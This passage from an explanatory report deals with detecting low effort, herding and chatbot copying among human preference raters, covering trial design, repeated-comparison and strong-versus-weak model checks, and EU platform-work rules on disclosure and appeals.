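Here m is the number of answers per rater, and ρ measures how strongly correctness is correlated across the same rater's answers. A ρ of 0.05 would mean that raters' accuracies typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points.

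| Answers per rater | Multiplier | Items needed in each condition | Raters needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,300 | 130 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,100 | 62 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 9,900 | 49 |

Having the same raters answer more items soon stops helping. The company would need at least 45 raters in each condition, no matter how many items each one answers.

If the same raters work in both conditions, their lasting differences in skill cancel out. If everyone's accuracy fell by exactly 5 points, 18 raters answering 50 items in each condition would be enough. But raters will probably react differently, and if their changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the test needs about 26 raters and 2,600 answers in total. This is less than half of the 6,200 answers needed with separate groups of raters answering 50 items each.

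### Randomising the rule

The strongest test randomly divides raters into four groups. Two groups receive an explanation of the scoring rule, and two hear only that the company checks quality. Within each pair, only one group's future work depends on the score.

Herding should be most common among raters who know that agreement counts and whose work depends on it. Copying to protect a score should be more common where work is at stake, while copying to save time should appear in every group. The gap in performance between recognisable and disguised test questions should also be widest where work is at stake. Random assignment should balance learning, fatigue and strain across the groups at the start.

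Showing that an explanation matters only when work is at stake takes about four times as many items as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Raters also talk to each other, and if the company assigns whole teams to the same condition to limit the effect of this, it has far fewer independent units to compare. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters in teams of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within teams. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters.

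Hata and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They asked 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers whether short descriptions matched parts of images, and randomly set the pass mark at 96 or 70 percent. Some workers could see their current rating and the pass mark, while others learned only whether the requester had accepted their work.

| Pass mark | Average rating if workers could see it | Average rating if they couldn't |
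|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the pass mark nor its visibility significantly affected accuracy. Workers who knew that 70 percent was enough still averaged about 94 percent. This is evidence against the prediction in Liu and colleagues' model that people well above a pass mark will ease off towards it. But the pass mark affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see a 96 percent pass mark, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. A company that looked only at its remaining workers might have believed that a strict, visible standard made people more careful.

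The experiment is much weaker evidence about herding or selective effort. The ratings came from obvious test questions, such as whether "a very tall sailboat" described a woman in a white dress. Workers had no contested opinion to conform to, and they could have recognised the tests and skimmed everything else. A similar trial with preference comparisons should use disguised questions and compare everyone's answers over the same number of early items, before many people leave.

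### Asking the same question twice

Between trials, a company can monitor effort by repeating comparisons that a rater has already judged. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which calls this self-consistency monitoring, allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest, the chance that they repeat their earlier choice is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

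The value δ is the share of carefully judged comparisons on which the rater's choice is a toss-up. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95 percent of their choices, and one who is careful on 80 percent of items and guesses on the rest repeats 86 percent. Telling these two apart takes roughly 90 repeated comparisons, with a 5 percent risk of failing the careful rater and a 10 percent risk of passing the less careful one. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, the repeats add 9 percent more work.

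When opinion is divided, repeats also reveal more about a rater's effort than expert checks do. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every item, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to hold the minority view. For a rater who is careful 90 percent of the time, one repeated comparison then provides about 16 times as much information as one expert check. The paper's calculations on real preference datasets also favoured repetition, most clearly where people were closely divided. But the researchers assumed values for δ and didn't ask people to judge the same comparisons twice.

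The paper also applies the two contracts described earlier, a pass-or-fail bonus and proportional pay, to the share of choices a rater repeats. In the 80–20 example, replacing expert checks with the same number of repeats would cut the company's loss from unobserved effort to about a sixteenth under proportional pay and a quarter under the bonus. In the paper's numerical experiments, repetition also usually left the company better off under either contract.

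Such a contract would also pay herders and copiers, as long as they keep giving the same answers. It could penalise honest raters who learn something between the two showings or who receive many close comparisons. A careful rater for whom 30 percent of items are toss-ups repeats only 85 percent of their choices, slightly fewer than the careless rater above. The company should compare repeat rates on the same items, allow ties, and ignore pairs where the guidelines changed between the two showings.

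Repeated items are better for detecting adaptation when each appears once in a scored block and once in an unscored block. If a rater changes more answers between a scored and an unscored block than between two unscored blocks, they are probably responding to the score.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another check, designed for chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user who is attentive on a share η of items chooses it with probability

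½ + η(μ − ½)

When μ is 0.74, an attentive user chooses the stronger model 74 percent of the time. Someone who guesses on half the items chooses it 62 percent of the time, and someone who always guesses chooses it 50 percent of the time. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's choices to estimate that person's attentiveness.

Cai and Li tested it on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. The attentive choices came from a reward model, and the rest came from coin flips. They kept the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. In four settings, the trained model's win rate against its original version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when they used everyone's data. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, since attentive users then had no stronger model to prefer.

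Fifty choices are too few to judge one person. If a company required users to choose the stronger model at least 34 times, it would flag about 13 percent of fully attentive users and pass about 23 percent of those who guessed half the time. The company must also know μ. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels, but 40 labels would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

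The check also treats unusual taste as carelessness. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will seem to be guessing. So will an attentive person who asks questions that both models answer about equally well. If such a person prefers the stronger model 60 percent of the time and the company assumes 74 percent, they will appear to guess on 58 percent of items. Cai and Li recognise the problem and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account.

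Paid raters who copy a good chatbot will usually choose the stronger model and look very attentive, so the check is better at detecting guessing than copying. A low result should lead to a closer look at the rater's work before any penalty.

### What to tell raters

Raters should know whether their scores depend on known answers, agreement or a reviewer's opinion, and what can happen if they score low. They should also know whether a block counts toward their score and whether they may use a chatbot. The company can keep individual test questions secret. Detailed payoff tables made people less truthful in Danz and colleagues' experiment, so it is better to start with a plain description than a page of formulas, and to give more detail to anyone who asks.

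*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) makes much of this a legal duty for digital labour platforms. It covers online work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it probably applies to many rating platforms. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters in automated decisions, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. They must do this by the worker's first working day and before any change that affects working conditions or how the platform monitors work.

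A European platform therefore can't keep a control group ignorant of the rule, but it can randomise how much extra explanation raters get, or whether a score affects their work at all. The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to infer workers' emotional state or process their private conversations. So a study of strain would need to avoid inferring how individual raters feel, and a platform couldn't use software to search private messages for signs of collusion.

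EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four did so on time and 23 did not. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* as the countries that had adopted the required laws.

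### Appeals

Even a fairly accurate check will eventually flag many honest raters. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of them each month, and the monthly results are independent, 46 percent will be flagged at least once within a year.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Workers have a right to an explanation and to a contact person with the authority and training to discuss the decision. They must also receive written reasons for a suspension. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers will be able to contest decisions affecting their working conditions. These rules are sensible for platforms outside Europe too.

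For a rater whose low score might cost them work, a fair appeal could go as follows:

1. The platform tells the rater which check raised the concern, how many items it used and how uncertain the result is. Paid work continues in the meantime unless there is strong evidence of fraud.
2. The rater sees some of the disputed items and can explain their answers. The platform then retires any test questions it has revealed.
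3. A reviewer who doesn't know the rater's score judges those answers, mixed with answers from other raters. The reviewer looks for a defensible reason as well as a match with the expected answer.
4. If doubt remains, the rater takes a fresh test of a different kind. Someone with unusual preferences, for example, could answer factual questions instead of more comparisons between a strong and a weak model.
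5. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the rater's access, corrects the score and pays for any work it wrongly rejected. It also fixes the test question or rule that caused the error, and checks whether it affected anyone else.

Some raters won't appeal, because they have found other work or don't expect a fair hearing. The platform should also review a random sample of their cases, since the success rate of appeals doesn't measure how often the check is wrong.
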